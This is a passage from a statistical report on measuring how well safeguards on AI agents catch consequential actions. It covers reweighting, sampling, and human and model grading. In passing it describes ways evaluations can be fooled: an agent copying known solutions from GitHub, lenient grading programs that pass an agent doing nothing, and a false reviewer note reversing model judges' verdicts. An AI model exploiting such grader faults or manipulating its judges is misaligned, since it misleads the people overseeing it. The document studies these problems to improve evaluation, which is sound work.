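Whether a category looks empty also depends on how tests are labelled. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public tests to the same 41 O*NET activities and finds tests for only 24 of them. The other 17 are physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues found tasks for 35 of the activities in a tenth as many tests. One likely reason is that they labelled individual tasks and let each count towards several activities, while *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* labels whole tests.

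A category that has tests may still contain little relevant evidence. In that mapping, the tests for assisting and caring for others include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and one of the two tests for developing objectives and strategies is a bar exam. Neither requires an agent to act, so neither could show whether a safeguard works. Before treating a category as covered, a developer should confirm that its tasks let the agent take consequential actions of the kind found in real use.

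Tasks that the labeller couldn't place also need a manual check. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 returned no domain for 8.0% of the sampled tasks and an invalid one for another 0.8%. These roughly 900 tasks are several times the number of legal labels in the whole sample, so some of them may belong in a category that appears empty. Real actions need an "other" category for the same reason. If many actions fall into it, the classification probably lacks a kind of work that users regularly give the agent.

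## Reweighting test results to the mix of real use

Office work accounts for half of the invented company's consequential actions in real use, but only a fifth of those in its test suite. The company could write more office tasks or give its existing office results more weight. Pollsters routinely weight responses because some groups answer surveys more readily than others. For example, Gelman and Carlin (2000), in *Poststratification and weighting adjustments*, note that well-educated people are much more likely to respond to national telephone polls.

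### Post-stratification

The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer sorts the test results into strata, calculates the safeguard's coverage in each one, and then averages those figures using the strata's real shares:

estimated coverage = Σ Wⱼ × cⱼ

Here Wⱼ is stratum j's share of real consequential actions, and cⱼ is the safeguard's coverage of the tested actions in that stratum. The formula would be exact if cⱼ were the coverage of real actions, because an overall average equals the weighted average of its parts. It is an estimate because it uses test results instead.

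Suppose that the company runs its 240 tasks and the agent gives up on 40 of them before attempting anything consequential. The other 200 tasks produce one consequential action each, 160 in software and 40 in office work. The safeguard catches 152 of the software actions (95%) and 34 of the office actions (85%), which is 93% overall. With the real shares, estimated at half each from the company's logs, the figure becomes:

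0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.90

True coverage is 80.75%, so reweighting cuts inflation by about a quarter, from 12.25 percentage points to 9.25. Rebuilding the suite with equal numbers of software and office actions would have the same effect.

Reweighting removes 3 points of the original inflation, but only 1 of those points came from the suite's mix of gradeable tasks. It removes the other 2 by raising the weight of office work from 30%, its share of real gradeable work, to 50%, so that gradeable office tasks stand in for ungradeable ones. This happens to help because the safeguard does worse on office work, whether gradeable or not.

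The weights have to be shares of consequential actions, because coverage is measured on those actions. The company could easily use shares of tool calls instead. Software accounts for 75% of its tool calls, so the result would be 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 92.5%, which removes only half a point of inflation. Zou (2026) faced a similar choice in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, which weights a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Matching the sample to the whole adult population would have made it look more like people who don't use assistants. Zou therefore multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by the group's adoption rate, much as the company multiplies each kind of traffic by its rate of consequential actions.

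Small errors in the assumed shares of real use have little effect on the estimate. If office work's true share were 53% instead of 50%, the estimate would change by only 0.3 points, because measured coverage in the two strata differs by 10 points.

The company can get the same 90% by weighting each result individually. *Post-Stratification* (Little, 1993) gives the weight as the sample size times the stratum's real share, divided by the number of results in the stratum. Each software action then counts as 200 × 0.50 / 160 = 0.625 actions, and each office action as 200 × 0.50 / 40 = 2.5.

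These weights apply to one test run only. If a new model stops early on more of the office tasks, each remaining office action needs a larger weight. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. The polls had identical designs, but the weighting factor for men ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each poll happened to reach a different ratio of men to women.

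### Weighting by the chance of selection

Sometimes the developer knows how likely each task was to enter the sample. Inverse-probability weighting, which goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gives each result a weight of one divided by that probability. A task with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten tasks. Coverage is then:

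estimated coverage = Σ (yₖ / πₖ) / Σ (1 / πₖ)

Here yₖ is 1 if the safeguard acted as intended on action k and 0 if it didn't, and πₖ is the probability that action k is selected.

Weighting can greatly change the mix of tasks, as in Wang and colleagues' sample of public test suites. They sampled 300 *WorkArena* tasks and the whole of *SWE-Lancer*. If the *WorkArena* tasks were a random selection, each would have a weight of about 56, while each *SWE-Lancer* task would have a weight of 1. The raw sample has about one and a half times as many *WorkArena* tasks as *SWE-Lancer* tasks, but after weighting the ratio would be 85 to 1.

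The method suits cases where the developer set the selection rates, for example by running only a tenth of the most expensive tasks. It also suits a sample of logged actions. If the invented company labels 8,500 of its 25,000 flagged tool calls, each labelled call represents about three flagged calls.

Weighting by known selection rates doesn't correct for what happens after selection. Some telephone surveys pick one adult per household, so they weight each answer by the number of adults in the household. Gelman points out that this gives large households too much weight, presumably because someone in them is more likely to be at home to answer. Weights closer to the square root of the number of adults fit the population better. Similarly, a developer who runs every tenth task knows each task's chance of being run, but not the chance that the agent will get far enough to attempt the consequential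 action. If agents give up mostly on hard tasks, the results will contain too few hard ones, and the developer would need to post-stratify by difficulty as well.

Post-stratification can also be more precise than inverse-probability weighting when every task had the same chance of selection. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a random sample of 90 men and 110 women from a population with equal numbers of each. Inverse-probability weighting leaves the plain average unchanged, with a standard error of 2.1. Post-stratification gives each sex half the weight and reduces the standard error to 1.4, because the estimate no longer depends on how many men the sample included.

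### Raking and multilevel models

Post-stratification needs the real share of every stratum. Suppose the company wants to divide the agent's actions by subject and by whether the request states what the agent may act on. That makes four strata, but the company may know only the separate totals: each subject accounts for half of real actions, and 60% of real actions follow a request with a stated scope.

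Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match. Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, traces the procedure to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan. Applied to the company's 200 test results, it works like this:

| Kind of action | Test results | After matching subject | After matching scope | After repeating |
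|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, scope stated | 150 | 94 | 67 | 78 |
| Software, scope not stated | 10 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Office, scope stated | 30 | 75 | 53 | 42 |
| Office, scope not stated | 10 | 25 | 64 | 58 |

The second adjustment upsets the first, since software drops from 100 to 83. After a few more rounds, both sets of totals are right.

But the totals don't determine the four individual shares. Raking estimates them by keeping the suite's own association between subject and scope, which puts 29% of the weight on office actions without a stated scope, though any share from 0% to 40% would match the totals. If the company has labelled a large enough sample of real actions for both traits, it should count the combinations and post-stratify. Raking is worth using when those counts don't exist or are too small to trust. Zhang's *Post-stratification and calibration* accordingly treats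 calibration, the family of methods that includes raking, as a relaxed form of post-stratification.

Adding more traits soon creates more strata, or cells, than the tests can fill. Gelman and Carlin calculate that dividing American adults by sex, two ethnic categories, four levels of education, four age groups and 50 states produces 3,200 cells. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, fitted a model that predicts each cell's average from data in that cell and others, then weighted the predictions by the cells' sizes in the population. Statisticians now call this multilevel regression with post-stratification.

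In a simple version, the estimate for each stratum is a compromise between its own results and a prediction from similar strata:

stratum estimate = (n × own coverage + k × predicted coverage) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of test results in the stratum, and k sets how much the prediction counts. If similar strata have similar coverage, k is large. Suppose the safeguard caught both actions in a stratum, the prediction is 90%, and k is 8. The estimate is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.9) / 10 = 92%, which is more believable than 100%. If the safeguard had caught 80 out of 80, the estimate would be 99%.

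A multilevel model is worth using when there are dozens of strata and some contain only a few results. It would add little to a comparison of 160 software actions with 40 office actions. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) classified more than 5 million web pages by language, length, type of domain and how prominently other sites link to the domain. They included every domain in the most prominent group, which makes up 0.001% of domains, and then weighted the model's estimates by the number of pages in each combination of these characteristics. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The model also corrects for errors by the programs that detect such text, and a similar correction would be useful to a developer who relies on a language model to label actions.

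In *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004) estimated opinion in each US state from national polls and could compare their estimates with the election results. A developer usually has no equivalent count of the actions that a safeguard missed.

### Overlap and equal coverage within a stratum

Reweighting gives the right answer only under two conditions. The first is overlap, meaning that every kind of real action has some counterpart in the test suite. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) states this as a sampling rule that any stratum present in the target population must have a nonzero chance of selection. Otherwise, calculating its weight means dividing by zero.

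The second condition is that the safeguard covers tested and untested actions within each stratum equally well. Survey statisticians usually justify this by assuming that everyone in a stratum was equally likely to be sampled. That assumption would be plausible if a company had chosen its office tasks at random from all its office work.

Choosing only tasks that a program can grade violates one of the two conditions, depending on how the developer defines the strata. If the invented company puts gradeable and ungradeable work in separate strata, overlap fails, because half of the real actions fall into strata with no test results to weight.

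If the company uses only the labels "software" and "office work", overlap seems to hold, because both strata contain tests. But coverage is no longer equal within them:

| Stratum | Coverage in tests | Coverage in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 95% | 90.5% |
| Office work | 85% | 71% |

With half of the weight on each stratum, these differences of 4.5 and 14 points average to the remaining 9.25 points of inflation. The office difference arises because all 40 office actions in the tests are invoice payments, which make up only 30% of consequential office actions in real use, according to the company's own counts. Reweighting counts each payment 2.5 times, so payments stand in for customer replies and other work that the suite never tested.

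A multilevel model can't replace the missing test results. When a stratum has no tests, n is zero and the formula returns the model's prediction unchanged. If the model predicts the same coverage for ungradeable work as for gradeable work on the same subject, the overall estimate is 90% again. The developer could lower the prediction for ungradeable work, but would have to assume by how much, because the test results provide no data for estimating the difference.

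Choosing better strata may help with part of the problem. Gelman and Carlin recommend dividing the population as finely as possible, which makes it more plausible that all members of a cell had the same chance of selection. Suppose the safeguard does worse on ungradeable work mainly because the requests don't state what the agent may touch. If the suite includes some gradeable tasks whose requests also leave this out, giving those tasks more weight would remove some of the remaining inflation. It would not correct for dangers that arise only in ungradeable work, such as a promise about price.

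Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the company's safeguard asks for approval before every outgoing message, and therefore catches all of the ungradeable office actions instead of 65%. True coverage would then be 93%, the same as the suite's original figure, and reweighting would lower that correct estimate to 90%.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured this risk with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They estimated the model's accuracy on new data without knowing who had left. In one scenario, the share of less active users rose, and reweighting older results to match reduced the estimate's average error from 0.12 to 0.01, on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. In another, a simulated fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. Reweighting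 treated these users as truly inactive, and the error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. Reweighting by a category such as "office work" can mislead in the same way if the category covers invoice payments in the tests and mostly correspondence in real use.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer results. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the invented company:

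200² / (160 × 0.625² + 40 × 2.5²) = 40,000 / 312.5 = 128

The 200 weighted results give an estimate about as precise as 128 equally weighted ones would. In Zou's survey, weighting the 1,999 respondents by age and education left the equivalent of about 1,800, and weighting by industry as well reduced that to about 1,300.

The standard error can be calculated directly from the strata. Gelman and Carlin's formula squares each stratum's share, multiplies it by the variance of the results in that stratum, divides by the number of results, and adds these terms together. The standard error is the square root of the total:

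√(0.50² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 160 + 0.50² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 40) = 0.0295

This is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 before reweighting. It is slightly more than the 2.7 points expected from an effective sample of 128, because the office results have both the larger weights and the larger variance.

Software that ignores the weights can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. Gelman reports a simulation for one question in a survey of New York families, in which the true standard error was 2.2 points but the formula for a simple random sample gave 1.2.

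With a standard error of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the company's estimate runs from about 84% to 96%, which excludes the true coverage of 80.75%. The interval accounts for chance variation among tests like the existing ones, but not for the error from leaving out ungradeable work. Running ten times as many similar tasks would make the wrong estimate look more certain, because the interval would shrink to about 88% to 92%.

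Adding tests where they are scarce still helps measure gradeable work. If the company rebuilt the 60 gradeable tasks in its exclusion record, most of them office tasks, and the agent again gave up on a sixth of all tasks, the company would have 175 software actions and 75 office actions. The standard error would fall to about 2.2 points. When the real shares are known before testing, Hait recommends sampling in proportion to them to avoid the loss from weighting afterwards, provided the strata are about equally variable and costly to test.

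### Extreme weights

The loss grows quickly when a stratum has a large real share but few tests. Suppose the company splits its software work by whether the action affects a system that customers are using. Such actions make up 20% of all real consequential actions, but only 2 of the 160 software actions in the tests. Each of those two then has a tenth of the total weight, so a single miss would lower estimated coverage by 10 points. The effective sample size drops from 128 to 37.

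The standard error may not even show the problem. If the safeguard catches both actions, the results in that stratum don't vary, so the stratum adds nothing to the calculated standard error. Yet two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with true coverage as low as 22%.

One remedy is trimming, which limits each weight. If the company allows no action to carry more than 2% of the original total weight, the effective sample size rises to about 93. But actions on customers' systems then make up less than 5% of the weighted mix instead of 20%. The estimate is steadier because trimming gives less weight to the actions that the company tested least. The company should choose the limit before seeing the coverage results, since it could otherwise pick the limit that gives the most flattering figure.

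Another remedy is to merge the thin stratum with a similar one. Recombining all the software actions restores the effective sample of 128, but it assumes that the safeguard works equally well on live systems and elsewhere. That may be reasonable for a prompt that appears before every deletion, but it is harder to justify for a classifier that has to recognise which systems are live. A multilevel model is a compromise between separating and merging the strata, because the two results in the thin stratum still affect the estimate but don't determine a fifth of it on their own.

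If neither remedy is convincing, the company can write more tests for live systems, but these would help only with actions that a program can grade.

### Two published uses in AI evaluation

Researchers have used these methods in AI evaluation, but the two studies below don't test safeguards, and they reweight results to match a collection the researchers already had rather than real use.

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, studied whether language models answer less accurately when people write in different styles. They had a model rewrite the questions in three test suites in the styles of 1,200 invented people. The model refused to rewrite some questions, including 21% of those in a common-sense suite and 10% of those in a programming suite. A further check removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. If hard questions were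 more likely to be lost, the remaining ones would overstate the tested models' accuracy.

To correct for this, the researchers averaged each original question's score across ten models and sorted the questions into ten strata of similar difficulty. They then weighted each stratum by its share of the original suite. They could do this because they had scores for every original question, including those whose rewrites they had lost. A developer has no comparable score for how a safeguard performs on the email about last year's price.

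Even in this favourable case, the lost questions may differ from the others in more than difficulty. Two models judged whether each rewrite still contained the answer, and they disagreed on about 15% of cases. When the researchers included some of these disputed rewrites, the results got worse about 88% of the time. Some of the rewrites may have been missing information, but others may have been valid and harder for the models to understand. Filtering out doubtful cases can therefore raise a score even after a correction for difficulty.

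Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, examined how much a supervisor can learn from a programming agent's reports. They extracted facts from the full records of 37 tasks and turned a sample of them into 4,799 usable questions. A model scored 92.7% when it read the full record and 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports. The 40.7-point gap measures how informative the reports are, not whether anything stops the agents' mistakes.

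Because the researchers sampled some categories of fact more heavily than others, they weighted each question by the number of eligible facts in its category at that stage of the task, divided by the number sampled. This restores the balance between categories but not within them. Facts that the model rated most important made up 56.7% of the eligible facts but 63.4% of the sampled questions, and the weights don't take these ratings into account.

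A smaller analysis in the same study shows that strata with few questions make reweighted estimates less precise. Xu and colleagues had two models judge which of 200 questions would matter to a supervisor. For the questions that one model considered relevant, the gap was 35.3 points (95% interval 26.6 to 43.5). Reweighting to the mix of the main study raised the gap to 41.9 points and more than doubled the width of the interval (23.1 to 58.9), because some strata contained only one question or very few.

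They also compared the 37 tasks with 39 others collected later. The first group had fewer hard tasks and a smaller average gap, at 39.1 points compared with 43.9. If difficulty explained the difference, giving both groups the same mix of easy and hard tasks should have brought the figures together. Instead, they moved slightly further apart, to 39.9 and 45.6. The researchers also collected the two groups at different times and used different versions of the instructions, so the cause remains unclear. A developer could make the same comparison between two test suites. If coverage still differs after reweighting both to the same mix of subjects, subject alone doesn't explain how hard an action is for the safeguard to catch.

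## Sampling and grading the tasks that have no automatic grader

Reweighting leaves the invented company's estimate 9.25 points too high because the company has no results from tasks that lack an automatic grader. To get those results, people have to examine a sample of those tasks and decide whether the safeguard worked in each case.

### Drawing the sample

The company can draw cases from its exclusion record or from logs of the agent's real use. The exclusion record lists 300 real requests that no program could grade, 90 for software and 210 for office work, and the company could run these in a sandbox. It could also grade the actions that the agent proposed in the logs. Logged actions are usually better evidence, because they come from real work and with the user's earlier messages. The excluded requests are more useful when privacy rules out the logs, or when the company wants to test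 a safeguard it hasn't released.

Consequential actions are too rare for a plain random sample of the logs to capture enough of them. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's API data, 10,000 random calls would contain about 80 irreversible actions. If half of those arose in ungradeable work, the sample would have 40 useful cases, and a coverage estimate near 70% would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Finding 200 useful cases would take 50,000 calls.

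The company can instead use the roughly 1,000 consequential actions it has already found by labelling 8,500 of its 25,000 flagged calls. About 500 of them come from tasks with no automatic grader, roughly 150 in software work and 350 in office work, and people can now grade some of these.

Oversampling of this kind doesn't bias the estimate as long as the company records each action's chance of selection and weights it accordingly. Suppose people grade 53 of the 150 software actions and 147 of the 350 office actions. Each software action had a 34% chance of being labelled and then a 35% chance of being graded, which is 12% overall, so it stands for about 8.3 real actions. Each office action stands for about 7. If the company also labelled 20,000 of the 475,000 unflagged calls and graded every ungradeable consequential action among them, each of those actions would stand for about 24. Cases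 that somebody adds by hand because they look interesting have no known chance of selection, so they don't belong in the estimate, though they may be worth studying.

The graders also need a definition of success. If an approval prompt counts as successful whenever it appears, the logs may be enough to grade it. But a prompt that says only "Send email?" doesn't tell the user that the email promises last year's price. The company might require the prompt to show what is at stake, and a person would have to judge whether it does. The rest of the example uses this stricter standard, which the company would also have to apply to its test results.

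### Consent, privacy and replay

Graders have to read real work to grade it. The user may have agreed to this, but the customer who asked about last year's price probably hasn't. The company can limit the intrusion by choosing graders who already have access to the correspondence, replacing names, and deleting the copies after grading. Heavy redaction can make grading impossible, since nobody can judge a promise about price with the price blacked out. If a case is too sensitive to show to graders, someone with access could write a realistic substitute, though it may be clearer than the original.

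Refusals can also bias the sample. Suppose users withhold a fifth of the office actions, and the safeguard's coverage is 20 points lower for those than for the rest. The sample would overstate office coverage by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, by the selection identity. The company should count refusals in each stratum and keep them in the real totals.

If the logs don't show what the safeguard did, or if the company wants to test a new version, the company has to replay the action. The safest way is to give the safeguard the recorded action and everything it would have seen at the time, then record its response without running the action. If the safeguard's decision depends on the result of a call, the call should run in a copy of the system with dummy passwords and no route to real mailboxes or bank accounts. If a classifier responds differently to the same input, the company can replay each action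 several times and use the average.

Replaying a whole task is riskier because the answer may have become available since the task was first done. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes an agent working on software problems that people had already solved. In several runs, the agent found the human solution on GitHub, and METR had to exclude those runs. An office agent with access to a current mailbox could likewise find the reply that a colleague eventually sent.

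### Dividing 200 actions between two strata

Software tasks with no automatic grader make up 15% of real consequential actions, and office tasks with no automatic grader make up 35%. Their contribution to total coverage is 0.15 times the software coverage plus 0.35 times the office coverage. If true coverage is 80% for the software tasks and 65% for the office tasks, they contribute 34.75 percentage points. If people can grade 200 actions, the precision of the estimated contribution depends on how the company divides those actions between the two groups.

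Equal allocation gives each stratum 100. The standard error of the contribution is then:

√(0.15² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.35² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.018

This is 1.8 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from office work, which has more than twice the weight of software. Proportional allocation follows the real shares, so software gets 60 actions and office work gets 140.

Neyman allocation also accounts for how much the results vary within each stratum. Each stratum gets cases in proportion to its share multiplied by its standard deviation, which is √(c(1 − c)) for a coverage rate c. Here the products are 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.060 for software and 0.35 × 0.477 = 0.167 for office work. Software therefore gets 0.060 / 0.227 of the 200 cases, or about 53, and office work gets 147.

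| Allocation | Software actions | Office actions | Standard error of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.8 points |
| Proportional | 60 | 140 | 1.6 points |
| Neyman | 53 | 147 | 1.6 points |

Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of cases, but here it barely improves on proportional allocation because the two strata have similar standard deviations. It also requires guessing the coverage rates in advance. A small pilot sample can supply the guess, but if the safeguard succeeds in every pilot case in a stratum, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns that stratum no further cases. Setting a minimum number of cases per stratum prevents this. If office cases take longer to grade, the company can divide each stratum's product of size and standard deviation by the square root of its grading time per case.

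Equal allocation still makes sense if the company wants a separate figure for each stratum. The standard error for software coverage alone is 4.0 points with 100 cases and 5.5 points with 53.

The gradeable half of the company's work contributes another 46 points to total coverage, with a standard error of about 1 point from the existing tests. If the 200 graded actions matched the true rates, the total would be 80.75%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points under Neyman allocation.

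### When the sample contains no misses

Suppose the graders look at 30 severe actions, such as large payments, and find that the safeguard acted on all of them. Its miss rate could still be well above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately:

highest plausible miss rate = 3 / n

If graders find no misses in n sampled cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 10% with 30 cases and 1% with 300. If the graders find one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n.

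Random sampling is impractical for finding 300 severe actions because they are so rare. If they made up a tenth of irreversible calls, or 0.08% of all calls, the company would need to sample about 375,000 calls to find that many. It would have to search for them deliberately, for example by selecting every payment above a certain amount.

The rule applies only if the cases are independent and the graders notice every miss. The company learns little about other payments from 300 payments by one clerk to the same supplier. If the graders notice only 80% of misses, the limit for 300 clean cases is 1.25% rather than 1%.

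As in the labelling of tool calls, recording a false miss can distort the estimate more than overlooking a real one. If graders mistakenly record a miss in 5% of the cases where the safeguard acted, a true miss rate of 1% will appear to be about 6%. A second person should check every reported miss. That person should also check a random sample of the reported successes, because checking only the misses could raise the coverage figure but never lower it.

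### Grading blind

A grader who knows that the safeguard allowed an action may look for reasons why that was right. To prevent this, the grader can first see only the request, the context and the proposed action, and write down whether the action is consequential and what the user needs to know before approving it. The grader then sees what the safeguard did. The grader shouldn't know which version of the safeguard is being tested or whether anyone later complained.

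Model judges need the same protection, even when they can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models an agent's full record and tools for inspecting the result. Adding one false sentence, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred correctly but still failed the run. Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the record reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

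In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in the experiment investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note, so more thorough investigation may not solve the problem. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success. A company should therefore keep earlier labels, user complaints and the safeguard's own verdict out of the judge's instructions.

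Without such a note, models may grade too generously. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of agents that used websites, operated desktop computers or controlled robots. Some detected as few as half of the failures. A majority vote among several answers from the same model didn't remove the bias. Having the model describe good performance before it saw the agent's work improved failure detection by up to 25 points.

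In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's closing message and found no detectable change in how often they accepted failed work.

### Letting a model grade most of the cases

A model can grade thousands of actions for the price of a few dozen human judgments, but its average will reflect its biases. In two-phase grading, the model grades a large sample, people also grade a small random one, and the difference between their verdicts on the small sample corrects the model's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalised this idea to many kinds of estimate. For a simple average, their method is the same as the difference estimator long used in survey sampling:

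corrected coverage = model's average on the large sample − average of (model's verdict − people's verdict) on the small sample

Suppose the company's model judge grades 2,000 actions that have no automatic grader and rates the safeguard as having acted as intended on 80% of them. People and the model then both grade another 200, drawn at random from the same work. The model counts 158 successes and the people count 137, so the model overcounts by 21 cases, or 10.5 percentage points. The corrected figure is 80 − 10.5 = 69.5%. Work without an automatic grader is half of the total, and the gradeable half contributes 46 points, so overall coverage is 46 + 0.5 × 69.5 = 80.75%.

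The standard error has one part for each sample. Suppose the 21-case difference arose because the model credited the safeguard in 25 cases where people saw a miss, and did the reverse in 4 cases. The variance of the difference is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average difference, as the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) imply. Here that is 29/200 − 0.105² = 0.134, and the standard error is:

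√(0.134 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000) = 0.027

The 200 human verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 68.5%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Adding the model reduces the standard error to 2.7 points, which would otherwise take about 290 human verdicts. Saving about 90 verdicts is useful, but perhaps less than the company might expect from 2,000 extra cases.

A poor judge would make matters worse. If the model gave its verdicts at random, half of them favourable, the standard error would rise to nearly 5 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing from the data how much weight to give the model. In the form that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses, the estimate is:

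people's average + λ × (model's average on the large sample − model's average on the small sample)

The model has no influence when λ = 0, and λ = 1 gives the same result as before, 68.5 + (80 − 79) = 69.5%. For the company's data, the best value of λ is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 69.2% with a standard error of 2.6 points.

The correction is valid only if the small sample is random and the model judge's verdicts don't depend on that sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. If the company used the 200 human verdicts to improve the judge's instructions, the judge would probably look more accurate on those 200 cases than on the other 2,000, and the correction would be too small. The company should tune the judge on a separate set of cases. Both samples also need to match the real mix of software and office work, or be weighted to match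 it.

A further adjustment is needed when people grade single actions but coverage is reported per session. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem for search engines, where people judge individual documents but the score is calculated for the whole query.

### Why an old correction may not fit a new agent

Li's results suggest that it is risky for the company to reuse its 200 human verdicts after upgrading the agent. Li had three models judge code changes by 35 versions of a programming agent on 250 tasks, without running the code, and compared their verdicts with the results of the tasks' tests. For the median agent version, the judges accepted 40% to 66% of the changes that failed the tests, depending on the judge. Among failed attempts at the same tasks, they accepted changes from the better half of the agent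 versions at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than changes from the rest.

A stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot. Whatever the reason, a correction measured on the old version would be too small for the new one. When Li used error rates from one version to correct the judges' verdicts on the next, the average error in the comparison between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

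Fiedler explains why the error can grow so much. Another common correction, called Rogan–Gladen, uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it accepts) and its specificity (the share of real failures it rejects):

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If the error rates were measured on a different agent, dividing by a small denominator magnifies the mismatch. When Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions, one model used as a judge had a denominator of 0.38 for the first model's answers and only 0.09 for the second's. Among the biology comparisons that used one set of error rates for both models, Fiedler found one where the corrected result confidently favoured the wrong model.

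These studies measure whether an agent's work or a model's answer is correct, and judging a safeguard may be easier or harder. Either way, the company can't know whether its old correction still holds without new human verdicts, so it should have people grade a fresh sample after every major change to the agent, the safeguard or the judge.

Li also found that a judge helps less with comparing two versions than with measuring one. On one set of web tasks, 100 human labels plus an ideal use of the judge were equivalent to about 164 human labels for measuring a single version, but only 130 for measuring the difference between two. On the programming tasks, 80 of which had human labels, the judge narrowed the interval for the difference by just 5%.

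### Errors in programs and rubrics

The estimate for the gradeable tasks can be wrong too. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the programs that grade 82 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a suite of professional work. A model looked for faults in each program and wrote examples that should expose them. The researchers confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 tasks, counting a fault as confirmed only if the program gave the wrong result on such an example. The number of tasks rises to 62 if it includes faults that a second model tried and failed to refute but that nobody had confirmed by running an example.

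Most of the faults made grading too lenient. One task required the agent to assign transactions to customers, but the program checked only five totals, so an agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and get full marks. The audit also covered 146 airline and banking tasks from *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. In 23 of them, an agent that did nothing would have received full marks, because the correct outcome left the database unchanged and the program checked only the database.

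The auditors were looking for examples that would fool the graders, and real agents may seldom produce them, so the 27 tasks don't imply that a third of ordinary runs get the wrong mark. A fault in marking the agent's work also doesn't necessarily affect a check on the safeguard. But the audit is a good reason to include some gradeable actions in the human sample. Checking 50 might reveal a common fault, although even if all 50 were marked correctly, an error rate of 6% would still be plausible by the rule of three.

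Automatic grading can also understate an agent's performance by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests written for one code change may reject other valid solutions. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency when they had models write new grading programs. On one suite of command-line tasks, the programs their own system wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

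A rubric, a compromise between a program and free judgment, divides grading into specific yes-or-no criteria that a model checks. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, with labels from practising bankers as the standard. The researchers' own system, Gandalf, was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria overall, with an error rate of 4.8% for checking stated figures and 16.1% for judging visual presentation.

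The tests of Gandalf also included 24 personal-assistant tasks involving messages, calendars and bookings, which are closer to the price email. Gandalf's overall error rate was 5.3%, but it was 13.6% on the group of criteria that includes rules on tone and on when to involve someone else. A rival system that was given only a text snapshot of the result, without access to the calendar or messaging tools, was wrong on 34.8% of those criteria. A judge assessing a safeguard should therefore have read-only access to the systems the agent changed.

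A rubric judge's strictness can also change with its instructions. When Dücker and colleagues added general guidance on banking conventions, Gandalf marked criteria as unmet 2.2 points more often, with no clear change in overall accuracy. The company should give the judge the same instructions for the 2,000 actions as for the 200, because different instructions would invalidate the correction.

A model judge can change its verdict on an answer even when its instructions stay the same. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the judge for a suite called *MCP-Atlas* graded the same answers twice at its most repeatable setting, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

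### Tests compared with human review

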